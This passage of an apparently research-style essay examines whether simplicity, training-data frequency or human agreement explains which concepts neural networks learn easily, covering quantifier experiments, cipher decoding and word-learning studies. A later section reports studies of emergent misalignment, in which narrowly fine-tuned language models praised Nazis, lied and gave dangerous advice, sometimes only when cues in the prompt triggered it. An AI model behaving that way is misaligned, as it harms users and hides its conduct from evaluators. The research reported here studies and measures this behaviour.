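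For example, three dots that are each red or not give eight situations. For each situation, we write 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. We can order the situations by the first dot, then the second, then the third, or we can order them by the number of red dots and use the first ordering to break ties.

| Order of situations | "the first dot is red" | "at least two dots are red" |
|---|---|---|
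| by first, second and third dot | 00001111 | 00010111 |
| by number of red dots | 00010111 | 00001111 |

Changing the order swaps the two concepts' strings, so the non-quantitative concept has the more regular string under the first order and the quantitative concept has it under the second. A compression score for quantifiers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher ordered the situations.

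### Comparing ease of learning with description length

The 2019 experiments compared only a few pairs. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025), in *Quantifiers That Are More Monotone Are Easier to Learn*, sampled a wide range of quantifiers from a grammar based on van de Pol and colleagues' language. They measured ease of learning by the area under the loss curve and compared it with each quantifier's degree of monotonicity.

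*Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* (Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2021) defines this degree as the proportion of the uncertainty about a quantifier that disappears once we know its minimal monotone extension. The extension is roughly the closest monotone quantifier that includes the original, so for "between 3 and 5" it is "at least 3". Suppose the number of red dots is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8.

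- "At least 3" is its own extension, so its degree is 1.
- "Between 3 and 5" is true for three of the nine numbers, which gives an uncertainty of 0.92 bits. Knowing whether "at least 3" is true reduces this to 0.67 bits, so the degree is 0.27.
- The extension of "an even number" is true for every number from 0 to 8. Knowing that it is true gives no information, so the degree is 0.

Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld found that quantifiers with a higher degree of monotonicity were easier to learn. A follow-up regression in *Cognitive Thermometers* used ease of learning and description length to predict the degree of monotonicity. Ease of learning had a much stronger effect. Adding it to description length explained significantly more of the variance, while the reverse explained very little more. The paper reports no coefficients or proportions of variance for these results, so readers can't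 tell how large the advantage was.

The comparison may also favour ease of learning for a reason unrelated to simplicity. Learning curves and the degree of monotonicity both depend on how often each situation occurs, but description length does not. For example, the exception in "at least 3 but not exactly 17" makes the formula longer, but it hardly affects the learning curve or the degree of monotonicity if situations with exactly 17 red dots almost never occur. Weighting situations differently, or removing quantifiers with rare exceptions, would show how much this matters. A different set of basic operations might also give description lengths that predict monotonicity better.

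A measure can also predict monotonicity without predicting which meanings have words. "Not all" and "at most 3" are both monotone, yet Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik acknowledge that apparently no language has a simple determiner for either. Carcassi and colleagues addressed part of this gap by simulating how a preference in learning could shape a language over 300 generations of ten small networks. Each network learned a quantifier from a limited sample of its parent's judgments. The first generation had random quantifiers, which are almost never monotone, but with some settings highly monotone quantifiers consistently emerged. This shows that a learning preference can produce the pattern found in languages, though not that it did so historically.

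### How adults learn new quantifiers

*Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals* (Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik, 2026) reports a comparable experiment with 372 English-speaking adults. Each person learned one meaning for the invented word "gleeb" from sentences such as "Gleeb of the squares are red", shown above a row of shapes. Participants judged 84 sentences with feedback and then 12 without. The table gives average accuracy on the last 12 and the percentage of people who got at least 10 of them right.

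| Meaning of "gleeb" | Accuracy | At least 10 of 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | 67% | 22% |
| an even number | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | 70% | 24% |
| the last 3 | 70% | 23% |
| not all | 67% | 43% |
| not only | 53% | 4% |

People learned "at least 3" best. Their odds of answering correctly were about 3.6 times as high for "at least 3" as for "an even number", 2.5 times as high as for "between 3 and 6" and 1.9 times as high as for "the first 3". The odds were 2.2 times as high for "not all" as for "not only".

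The evidence for monotonicity is weaker than these figures suggest, because "at most 2" is also monotone and people did not learn it significantly better than either non-monotone quantifier. Ramotowska and colleagues point out that people had trouble when no shape had the target colour. In those cases, accuracy was only 50% for "at most 2" and "an even number", which are both true of zero, compared with an average of 87% for the other two quantifiers in that comparison. This difficulty could have hidden an advantage for "at most 2".

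Adults might also do better on some meanings because they already know similar words. Many of them guessed that "gleeb" meant "most", "some" or "half". To control for this, the researchers divided people by whether they had described the correct meaning, a different determiner, or neither. "At least 3" was still easier than "an even number", and "between 3 and 6" was now significantly easier than "an even number" too. The advantage of "at least 3" over "the first 3" and "the last 3" was no longer significant.

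Word frequency doesn't explain the difference between "not all" and "not only". In the corpus the researchers checked, "not only" was more than twice as common, yet people found it much harder to learn. Only two of the 46 people who tried to learn it got at least 10 answers right. Ramotowska and colleagues conclude that "not only" is learnable, but if all 46 had been guessing, there would have been about a 22% chance of two or more reaching that score.

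English grammar is a better explanation. "Gleeb of the squares" has the form of "most of the squares", and nobody says "only of the squares", so people may never have considered the "only" meaning. Ramotowska found no difference between the two quantifiers in an earlier experiment that left out "of the". So the difficulty may come from the sentence frame rather than the concept, which would also explain why the two quantifiers have similar results for the LSTMs and similar description lengths.

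Research on baboons gives some evidence that doesn't depend on grammar. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a 2019 study by Emmanuel Chemla and colleagues in which baboons learned monotone and convex rules equally easily, and both more easily than non-convex rules. Baboons have no words for quantities, so such words can't explain why they learned convex rules more easily.

The measures agree best on monotonicity and least on conservativity.

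| Property | Description length | Compression estimate | LSTMs | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monotone | shorter on average | simpler | faster | better for "at least 3", unclear for "at most 2" |
| quantitative | shorter on average | often more complex | faster | better, but not after controlling for strategy |
| conservative | shorter on average, equal for "not all" and "not only" | often more complex | no difference | better when the sentence contains "of the" |

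### Whether general learners share one order of difficulty

In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose that ease of learning is more fundamental than any measure of description length. Their ease-of-learning invariance thesis holds that the order of difficulty of meanings is the same for all sufficiently general learners, up to something like the additive constant in the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. It also holds that the properties of human words follow this order. Their main evidence is that LSTMs and transformers largely agree on which quantifiers are easier.

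They concede that the unqualified thesis is false because, by the no-free-lunch results, learners with different biases will disagree over the space of all concepts. They therefore limit it to "sufficiently natural spaces" of meanings and say that defining these spaces is the central problem of their research programme. Until they do, the thesis is hard to test. If two learners disagreed about some set of meanings, one could always reply that the set wasn't natural enough, which is the circularity described in the first section. Specifying the meanings in advance, for example as all quantifiers below a certain length in a stated grammar, would avoid this.

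The comparison with Kolmogorov complexity also supports less than the thesis claims. Even if a meaning's difficulty differed between learners by at most an additive constant, two learners could still rank meanings of similar difficulty differently, just as the invariance theorem allows two programming languages to rank short strings differently. Nobody has shown that such a bound exists for learners, because nobody has shown that one learner can imitate another with a fixed overhead, as one programming language can interpret another.

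For some pairs of learners, no such constant exists. On parity, for example, the gap between a rotation-invariant kernel and a learner that picks the shortest rule grows without limit as the number of properties increases. A flexible enough kernel can fit any labelling of a finite set of distinct inputs, so kernels can't easily be excluded as insufficiently general.

Two architectures are too few to establish the thesis, especially since LSTMs and transformers both learn by gradient descent and received the same kind of input in these experiments. The conservativity results show that the input can matter a lot, since an encoding that treated A and B differently could make "not all" easier than "not only", or the reverse, without any change to the architecture. Atanov and colleagues' work on images also suggests caution, because their two architectures largely stopped agreeing once the test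 included labellings that people don't use.

Ramotowska and colleagues note that the LSTMs learned "the last 3" more slowly than "the first 3", while adults did equally well on both. "An even number" would be a good test for other learners. An LSTM can solve it by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it at each red dot, but a transformer has no such running memory within a single pass, so the concept might be harder for it to learn, relative to other concepts. A broader test would use learners that don't rely on gradient descent, such as the Bayesian learner that Johnson (2021) applied to the same properties in *Semantic Universals in Bayesian Learning of Quantifiers*.

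## Training-data frequency as a rival explanation

The LSTMs that learned quantifiers saw only artificial examples, and the researchers decided how often each kind appeared. Most pretrained models learn from data without this control, so frequency could explain their naturalness effects. To test this, a researcher first has to decide what to count, because a concept can be common by one count and rare by another.

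### What to count

There are at least four kinds of frequency.

- Instance frequency is how often things that fall under the concept occur in the data.
- Name frequency is how often the word or phrase for the concept occurs.
- Co-occurrence frequency is how often two related terms, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together.
- Task frequency is how often the data show someone applying the rule.

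"Red if and only if large" covers every large red thing and every small thing that isn't red, so a collection of photographs probably contains more instances of it than of "red". But English has no word for it, and hardly anyone sorts things that way. Instance frequency therefore can't explain why a pretrained model would learn "red" faster, although the frequency of the concept's name or of tasks that use the concept could.

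Names are the easiest to count. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the captions of several image collections. For names of several words, they looked for captions containing every word. This can produce false matches, since a caption about a lion statue by the sea would count towards "sea lion".

To count instances, they used a pretrained model that tags the contents of images. Such a model probably makes more mistakes on rare concepts, where an accurate count matters most. In 5% to 36% of image–caption pairs, depending on the collection, the concepts they found in the caption did not overlap at all with those they found in the image. Instances are even harder to count in text, because a sentence about a sparrow is about a bird even if it doesn't contain the word "bird".

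In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated how often the training data states a fact from how often the fact's two terms occur together. They searched about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for some 10,000 terms, and counted a pair whenever both terms appeared in the same training sequence. Counting by document gives slightly higher numbers, because long documents are split for training and the model may never see the two terms together. The estimate works well for facts like "Paris is the capital of France". It is less reliable for general knowledge, since a text can explain what a historian is without using the phrase "researching history".

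Tasks are the hardest to count, because people rarely label what they are doing. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how often web text uses each shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They searched a large collection of web text for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" (the name for a shift of 13), then read the results and removed irrelevant ones, such as mentions of a gene named ROT2. They also tried searching for common words in encoded form, but found too many false matches. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which is also the abbreviation of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

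Searching for phrases misses tasks that people do without naming them, such as alphabetizing a list. McCoy and colleagues also had to assume that their collection resembled the training data of the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Common and rare tasks of similar complexity

Shift ciphers help separate frequency from simplicity. All 25 shifts use the same rule with a different number, so their description lengths differ by at most a few bits. McCoy and colleagues asked the models to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift. The prompt stated the shift and included an example.

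The version of GPT-4 available in 2023 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and 0% on the rest. The three shifts GPT-4 could decode were the most common in web text. If difficulty depended on the size of the shift, GPT-4 should have done about as well with a shift of 2 as with shifts of 1 and 3, but it scored 2%.

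The shift of 3 gives the clearest evidence for frequency. It is common mainly because Julius Caesar used it, a reason unrelated to its simplicity, so comparing it with a shift of 2 is close to a natural experiment. The other two common shifts give less clear evidence. People often choose a shift of 1 as an illustration because it is the smallest, so it is common partly because it is simple. Two shifts of 13 bring every letter back to where it started, so every example of encoding with rot-13 is also an example of decoding.

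Frequency doesn't fully explain the order either. Rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in the web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from that web text, since rot-13 appears mostly in online forums and the other two mostly in texts that explain ciphers. Alternatively, a model may learn more from one explanation than from many encoded forum posts, in which case a simple count is the wrong measure.

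They found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convert a sentence to Pig Latin | add "-ay" | 39% | add "-uv" | 13% |
| form an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| apply a function to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| sort words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

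The common function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use.

Some of these pairs are less well matched than the ciphers. Finding the second letter of a word may be harder than finding the first for a model that reads text in chunks of several letters, and reverse alphabetical order adds a step to ordinary alphabetical order. For sorting, though, McCoy and colleagues show that reversing an order is not hard in itself. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but descending order only 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

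McCoy and colleagues also used Pig Latin to test more than two levels of frequency. Its variants differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. In another large text collection, they found 68 uses of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at converting sentences into these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. The counts are small, so they rank the variants only roughly. Frequency also made no significant difference when the models translated back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

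### Results for newer models

These percentages describe models from 2023. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group tested OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in reasoning. o1 did much better than the earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative patterns.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Prabhakar and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B also did worse on uncommon shifts. The 2026 paper tested a method that generates instructions for a task, and these instructions helped more on uncommon shifts than on common ones. This may be because they explain what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could carry out the individual steps but had not learned from rare examples how to combine them. The gains were uneven, however. With a shift of 10, Llama's accuracy improved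 but GPT-4o's fell.

A more recent model, GPT-5, also does worse on unfamiliar material. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) compared its performance on 1,681 small programs in a standard form and in a form that goes against expectations. GPT-5 was less accurate on the unexpected form even though it used more tokens, and allowing it more tokens did not solve the problem. The paper concludes that what a model absorbs in training confounds studies of reasoning. The comparison supports the frequency explanation only if the two forms are otherwise equally difficult, which is harder to establish for programs than for ciphers.

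No one seems to have published a repeat of the cipher tests on the strongest models of 2026. If those models decode every shift correctly, their accuracy can't reveal an effect of frequency, but the number of tokens they use to reach the answer still could.

### Frequency and linear representation

Frequency may also affect how a model represents what it has learned. A linear probe reads a yes-or-no concept from a model's activations, but Merullo and colleagues studied relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. When a language model completes "The largest city in France is", it starts with an activation *s* for "France" in a middle layer and ends with an activation *o* from which it predicts "Paris". The layers in between carry out a complicated nonlinear computation. For some relations, though, a linear formula approximates it well:

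o ≈ Ws + b,

with the same *W* and *b* for every country. The researchers estimated *W* and *b* for each relation from eight examples, by measuring how *o* responds to small changes in *s*.

The researchers tested a formula by using it to calculate how to change the activation for one subject so that the model would give the answer for another. For instance, a change to the activation for "France" might make the model answer "Tokyo". The relation's causality score is the proportion of such changes that work.

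They compared these scores with co-occurrence counts for 24 factual relations. Two of their models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, have public training data and saved copies from different stages of training, so they could count what each model had trained on by each stage. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject occurred and 0.59 for the object. A concept's name can therefore be common in the training data even when examples of the relation are not.

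Relations consistently had causality scores above 0.9 once their pairs had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (which has 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to establish this.

The copies saved during training provide stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models alone. For example, the relation between countries and their largest cities is equally simple at every stage of training, but its count keeps growing. Relations with high enough counts usually had high scores even very early in training, while some rare relations still had low scores at the end, so the amount of training alone can't explain the difference.

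A model can also answer correctly without a good linear formula. A star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples, but the relation's causality was only 44%. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42, possibly because co-occurrence counts are a poor measure for this kind of knowledge.

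Merullo and colleagues also used scores for how well the linear formulas worked to predict how often the object of a relation had appeared in the training data. About 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, but individual predictions could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times, and the predicted count was 5,826 based on her relation to Prince William but only 131 based on her relation to Prince Harry. Even so, linear structure predicts frequency well enough that a researcher who uses linear structure to measure naturalness may partly be measuring frequency.

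The researchers do not claim that frequency causes linear representations. To test that, they would have had to retrain the models on data with different counts, and they lacked the resources.

### Frequency in image–text models

Udandarao and colleagues looked for the same kind of relationship in models trained on images and captions. They tested ten versions of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish", and 24 models that generate images from text. Performance on a concept was roughly

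a + b log₁₀(frequency),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as increasing it from 100,000 to a million. The trend held for training collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs, and whether the researchers counted concepts in images, in captions or in both.

The plots average over concepts of similar frequency, which hides how much performance varies among equally common concepts. Simplicity or human agreement could still explain much of that variation. The main plots for image generators use an automatic rating of how attractive the images are. This rating is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a concept, though the researchers report similar trends for other scores.

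The trend may arise because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues analysed models trained on a collection of 200 million image-text pairs with the 50 million most similar to the test images removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained.

They also found the trend in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts. This matters because the same concepts tend to be common in every web collection, with correlations between the concept counts of different collections ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. A concept that is common but easy for some unrelated reason would therefore seem to support the frequency explanation in each collection. The most convincing test would check whether a concept becomes easier in a collection where it is more common.

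Udandarao and colleagues also assembled test images of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet, although the gap seemed to narrow for larger models. Frequency may not explain the whole gap, since wormsnakes are also easy to confuse with other snakes.

These tests can't separate name frequency from instance frequency either. A model could distinguish the tropical kingbird from every other bird by sight and still fail because it had rarely seen the name. Training a linear probe on labelled photographs would remove the need to know the name. A much weaker trend with the probe would suggest that the names were the main difficulty.

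### How language models and children learn words

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared frequency with other explanations. They trained four language models from scratch and tracked how well each predicted 611 words that children learn early. They counted a word as learned when its average surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the model's lowest level. For children, they used the age at which half say the word, according to their parents.

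They then tried to predict when each word was learned from its frequency, its length in letters, its grammatical class, the average length of the sentences it appears in, and how concrete people judge its meaning to be. To measure frequency, they counted each word in the models' training text or, for children, in recorded speech to children.

| | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| variance explained by frequency alone | 91–94% | 1% |
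| variance explained by all five properties | 92–95% | 43% |
| more frequent words | learned earlier | learned earlier |
| longer words | learned earlier | learned later |
| more concrete words | no significant effect | learned earlier |

Concreteness is the property closest to what people might mean by calling a concept natural. It made words easier for children to learn but had no detectable effect on the models once frequency was controlled for. The four models were trained only on text, so this result may not hold for models also trained on images.

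The figure of 91–94% overstates the importance of frequency for learning concepts, because the measure of learning depends directly on frequency. In one model, the surprisal of "for" was 14.9 bits with random guessing and 4.4 bits at best, so the word counted as learned once its surprisal fell below about 9.7 bits, about halfway between the two. A model can reach that threshold by giving "for" a probability of 1 in 800 in every context, and "for" is more common than that in English. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, their models' predictions approached the raw frequencies of words. By this measure, a model can count as having learned a common word before it learns anything about what the word means.

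Frequency can also make two measures of learning seem to agree. Chang and Bergen found that the words the models learned early were also the words they predicted best at the end of training, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. After Chang and Bergen adjusted both measures for frequency, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.46. Two measures of naturalness could agree for the same reason, so their agreement is weak evidence of a common property unless the study has accounted for frequency.

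The results for children show that adjustment can also reveal an effect. In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025), frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variance in when children learn words, which was not significant. But adding frequency to the other properties raised the explained variance from 36% to 42%, and in that analysis children clearly learned more frequent words earlier. Children learn some very common words, such as "if", late, which probably hides the benefit of frequency until the analysis accounts for the type of word.

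### Frequency as confounder and as mediator

Frequency and ease of learning can be related directly, because each occurrence of a concept gives the model more training signal. They can also be related indirectly, because people talk more about concepts they find simple or useful, so frequency carries information about simplicity and human agreement. For example, "red" is more common in text than "red if and only if large" partly because it is a simpler and more useful way to sort things.

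Whether a study of simplicity should control for frequency depends on how the two became related. Frequency is a confounder if it affects both the measure of simplicity and how easily the model learns. For example, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is common because countries use different temperature scales, and it has a short name because it is common. In a description language that includes "convert to Fahrenheit" as a basic operation, its description is shorter than that of (7/5)*x* + 31. A researcher who used this language would find that the function with the shorter description was easier for GPT-4, although frequency caused both the short description and the high accuracy. Controlling for frequency would remove this false effect of simplicity.

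Frequency is a mediator if simplicity has its effect through frequency. For example, people may choose a shift of 1 because it is the simplest cipher, which makes it common in text, and a model then learns it from that text. Simplicity does make the cipher easier for the model in this case, but only because people write about it more. Controlling for frequency would remove this effect as well.

Controlling for frequency is right when testing whether the network itself has an inductive bias toward simple concepts, but wrong when testing whether simple concepts tend to be easier for models trained on human text. The same issue arises with human agreement if models inherit human categories from what people write. A study that finds no effect of human agreement after controlling for frequency may have removed the process by which agreement matters.

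Most concepts probably involve both kinds of relationship, and a corpus count can't separate them. Chang and Bergen found a correlation of −0.64 between frequency and concreteness, so adjusting for frequency removes about 41% of the variance in concreteness. The adjustment removes the same amount whether that variance reflects a false effect or a real one.

Controlling for frequency can also introduce an error. Suppose people mention a concept often either because it is simple or because it is important to them. Among concepts they mention equally often, the complicated ones will then tend to be more important. If people also explain important concepts more carefully, those complicated concepts will be easier for a model to learn than they otherwise would be. Comparing concepts of equal frequency would then understate how much simplicity helps.

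Counting errors usually have the opposite effect. If the count misses many uses of a concept, adjusting for the count removes only part of the effect of frequency. Simple and widely shared concepts will still tend to be more common than the count suggests, so the remaining effect of frequency will look like an effect of simplicity or human agreement. This problem is probably worst for tasks, which are the hardest to count and may matter most when a model has to apply a rule.

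## What reported naturalness effects actually measured

Two disputes about language models show how hard it can be to tell whether a naturalness effect comes from simplicity, frequency or human agreement. One is about how models generalize from harmful training examples. The other is about whether they learn human languages more easily than altered versions that nobody speaks.

### Harmful about everything or only about medicine

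Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie in response to factual questions and give dangerous medical advice. Other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

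Suppose every training example pairs a medical question with a harmful answer. The rules "the answer is harmful" and "the answer is harmful if and only if the question is about medicine" both fit these examples. A model that follows the general rule gives harmful answers on every topic, while one that follows the narrow rule still answers other questions well. The learner who had seen only large objects faced the same kind of choice, between "red" and "red if and only if large".

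Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2026) argue that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to achieve.

Simplicity, frequency and human agreement all predict this result. The general rule has a shorter description, because the narrow one adds a condition about the topic. The pretraining text probably contains more people who are malicious about everything than people who are harmful about medicine and helpful about the rest. English also has words for the general disposition, such as "malicious", but none for the narrow one.

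Efficiency and stability seem closest to simplicity because they are properties of a solution in a particular network, but they also depend on what that network has already learned from human text. If that text contains many malicious speakers, the model may have a feature for them, and fine-tuning may need only a small change to activate it. The general solution would then be simple for this model because such speakers were frequent in the text, and the feature would match a human concept because people wrote the text. A measure based on pretraining text would reflect frequency more directly. However, the general rule applies to more topics than the narrow one, so it would affect more of any varied collection of text, even one with no malicious speakers.

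It is also hard to show that a solution is narrow. *Conditional misalignment* warns that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. A model that behaves well on the usual test questions may therefore have learned a rule that depends on some feature of the prompt other than its topic.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that reported misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the score that counts as misaligned. A loss of ability can also be counted as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates often had very different profiles. A single rate may therefore combine the effects of several learned rules.

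### The search for a narrower solution

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, which might move the model from one solution to another. They then looked for a trained model that had learned the financial advice at least as well as another but behaved better on unrelated questions. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the largest gaps shrank as they added test questions.

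This is weak evidence that the general solution is easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues tried the schedules on only one model and one training set, and acknowledge that every run may have ended at the same solution. None of the schedules rewarded the model for behaving well on other topics, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the narrow rule is to learn when the training data require it.

Another result suggests that some or all of the misalignment may come from something other than learning a harmful rule. The experiment used two training sets of answers to chemistry questions on the website Stack Exchange, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both made the model more misaligned in general, although the downvoted answers had a larger effect. The upvoted answers contain no harmful rule to generalize, so part of the effect may come from forgetting, as new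 training wears away the model's earlier safety training.

If forgetting were the whole explanation, the fine-tuned model should resemble the pretrained model from before safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' harmlessness scores question by question. The average correlation was 0.30 on both 1,414 ordinary questions and 320 questions about harmful topics, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's scores. That figure may overstate the influence of pretraining, because some questions give any model more opportunity to answer harmfully than others do.

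### Distance from the training examples

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question how general the general solution is. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts and averaged its activations. They then measured the distance from this average to the activations for each of 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model rated how evil the model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

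Prompts farther from the training examples led to less evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern comes from fine-tuning rather than from the prompts alone.

The relation is probably much weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them in bins of up to 20 and averaged the evilness scores in each bin. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts at similar distances. If the correlations are between bins, as this procedure suggests, a correlation of about −0.23 between individual prompts would be enough to produce the reported −0.73. The −0.73 is therefore not comparable with the 0.30 that Zhang and colleagues found for individual questions. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest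 correlation for each combination, although they show that the relation holds across many layers.

Open-endedness may also explain part of the link between distance and evilness. For three of the four training sets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training examples, and an open-ended prompt gives a model more freedom to say something evil. For the fourth, insecure code, open-endedness and distance weren't strongly related, yet distance still predicted evilness, so open-endedness can't explain the whole effect.

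Changing the format of the training data is a more direct test. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code while keeping its content. For example, a false claim about who may donate blood became a function that returned the false answer. They did the same with statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turned the insecure code into advice about programming. Misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% from the advice format to the code format. The word "harmful" applies equally to both versions of the medical advice, so human agreement about what is harmful can't explain the difference.

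Li and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The directions learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure code direction raised it to 15.3%.

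These results suggest that different training sets teach a model different rules, which people group as "misaligned". If so, the human concept comes partly from the judge that scores the answers and need not correspond to a single concept in the model. But a direction learned from code may also contain features for writing code, which could make it look unrelated to another direction even if the two share a harmful component.

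Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. When they prompted four ordinary models to act evil, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged only −0.08. But it was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, and fine-tuning the second model on insecure code gave almost the same correlation, −0.65. The persona explanation therefore seems wrong for some models, but this test doesn't rule it out for all of them.

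None of these experiments compares the general rule with the narrow one, so they don't contradict the finding that the general solution is easier to achieve. They do show that the learned behaviour lies between the two rules, since it spreads to other topics but weakens with distance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about what a model has learned. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers equalized the lengths of the responses.

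### English with its word order changed

A language can be treated as a concept, because its grammar separates strings of words that belong to it from those that don't. In a 2023 newspaper article, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs such as ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by altering English sentences and training the language model GPT-2 small from scratch on each altered version.

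They trained five models per language and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences throughout training. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens. Each group of altered languages had its own control, either plain English or English with the same extra symbols in a more natural place.

| Alteration | How it works | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
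| random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | highest |
| fixed shuffle | one random order for each sentence length | next highest |
| local shuffle | a fixed order within groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | lower, especially for small groups |
| even–odd | every other token first, then the rest | close to English |
| reversal | all or part of the sentence backwards | close to the control |
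| delayed marker | singular or plural marker placed four tokens or words after the verb | very close to the control |

The controls had the lowest perplexity in every group. Because the differences were small for the delayed markers, Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the marker. The model trained on the control predicted it best. Among the altered versions, models predicted the marker better when it was delayed by four tokens than by four words. People probably don't divide text into tokens, so this difference reflects how the models encode text.

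This design controls for frequency much better than studies of pretrained models do, because all the networks started with random weights and each token appeared as often in the shuffled versions as in the original. The altered languages still differed from the original in being unlike anything people speak and, in some cases, much less predictable.

### What the critics dispute

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the hardest languages to learn were just more complex or random. They are clearly right about the random shuffle. Specifying a random order for ten different tokens takes log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits, or about 2.2 bits per token. If the original tokens almost determine their own order, shuffling them randomly multiplies perplexity by up to about 4.5, even for a learner that knows everything about the language.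 The higher perplexity is therefore not evidence of a bias in the network.

The fixed shuffle is a different case, because anyone who knows the orders can restore the original sentences. Listing a random order for every sentence length up to 30 takes about 1,400 bits. A learner that could find these orders would need to store them only once, which would add less than 0.001 bits per token over five million tokens. This added description length is too small to explain the difficulty, which seems to depend on whether the network can find and use the orders. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anything Goes?* that a model predicting one token at a time has no direct access to the sentence's length, which it needs to choose the right order.

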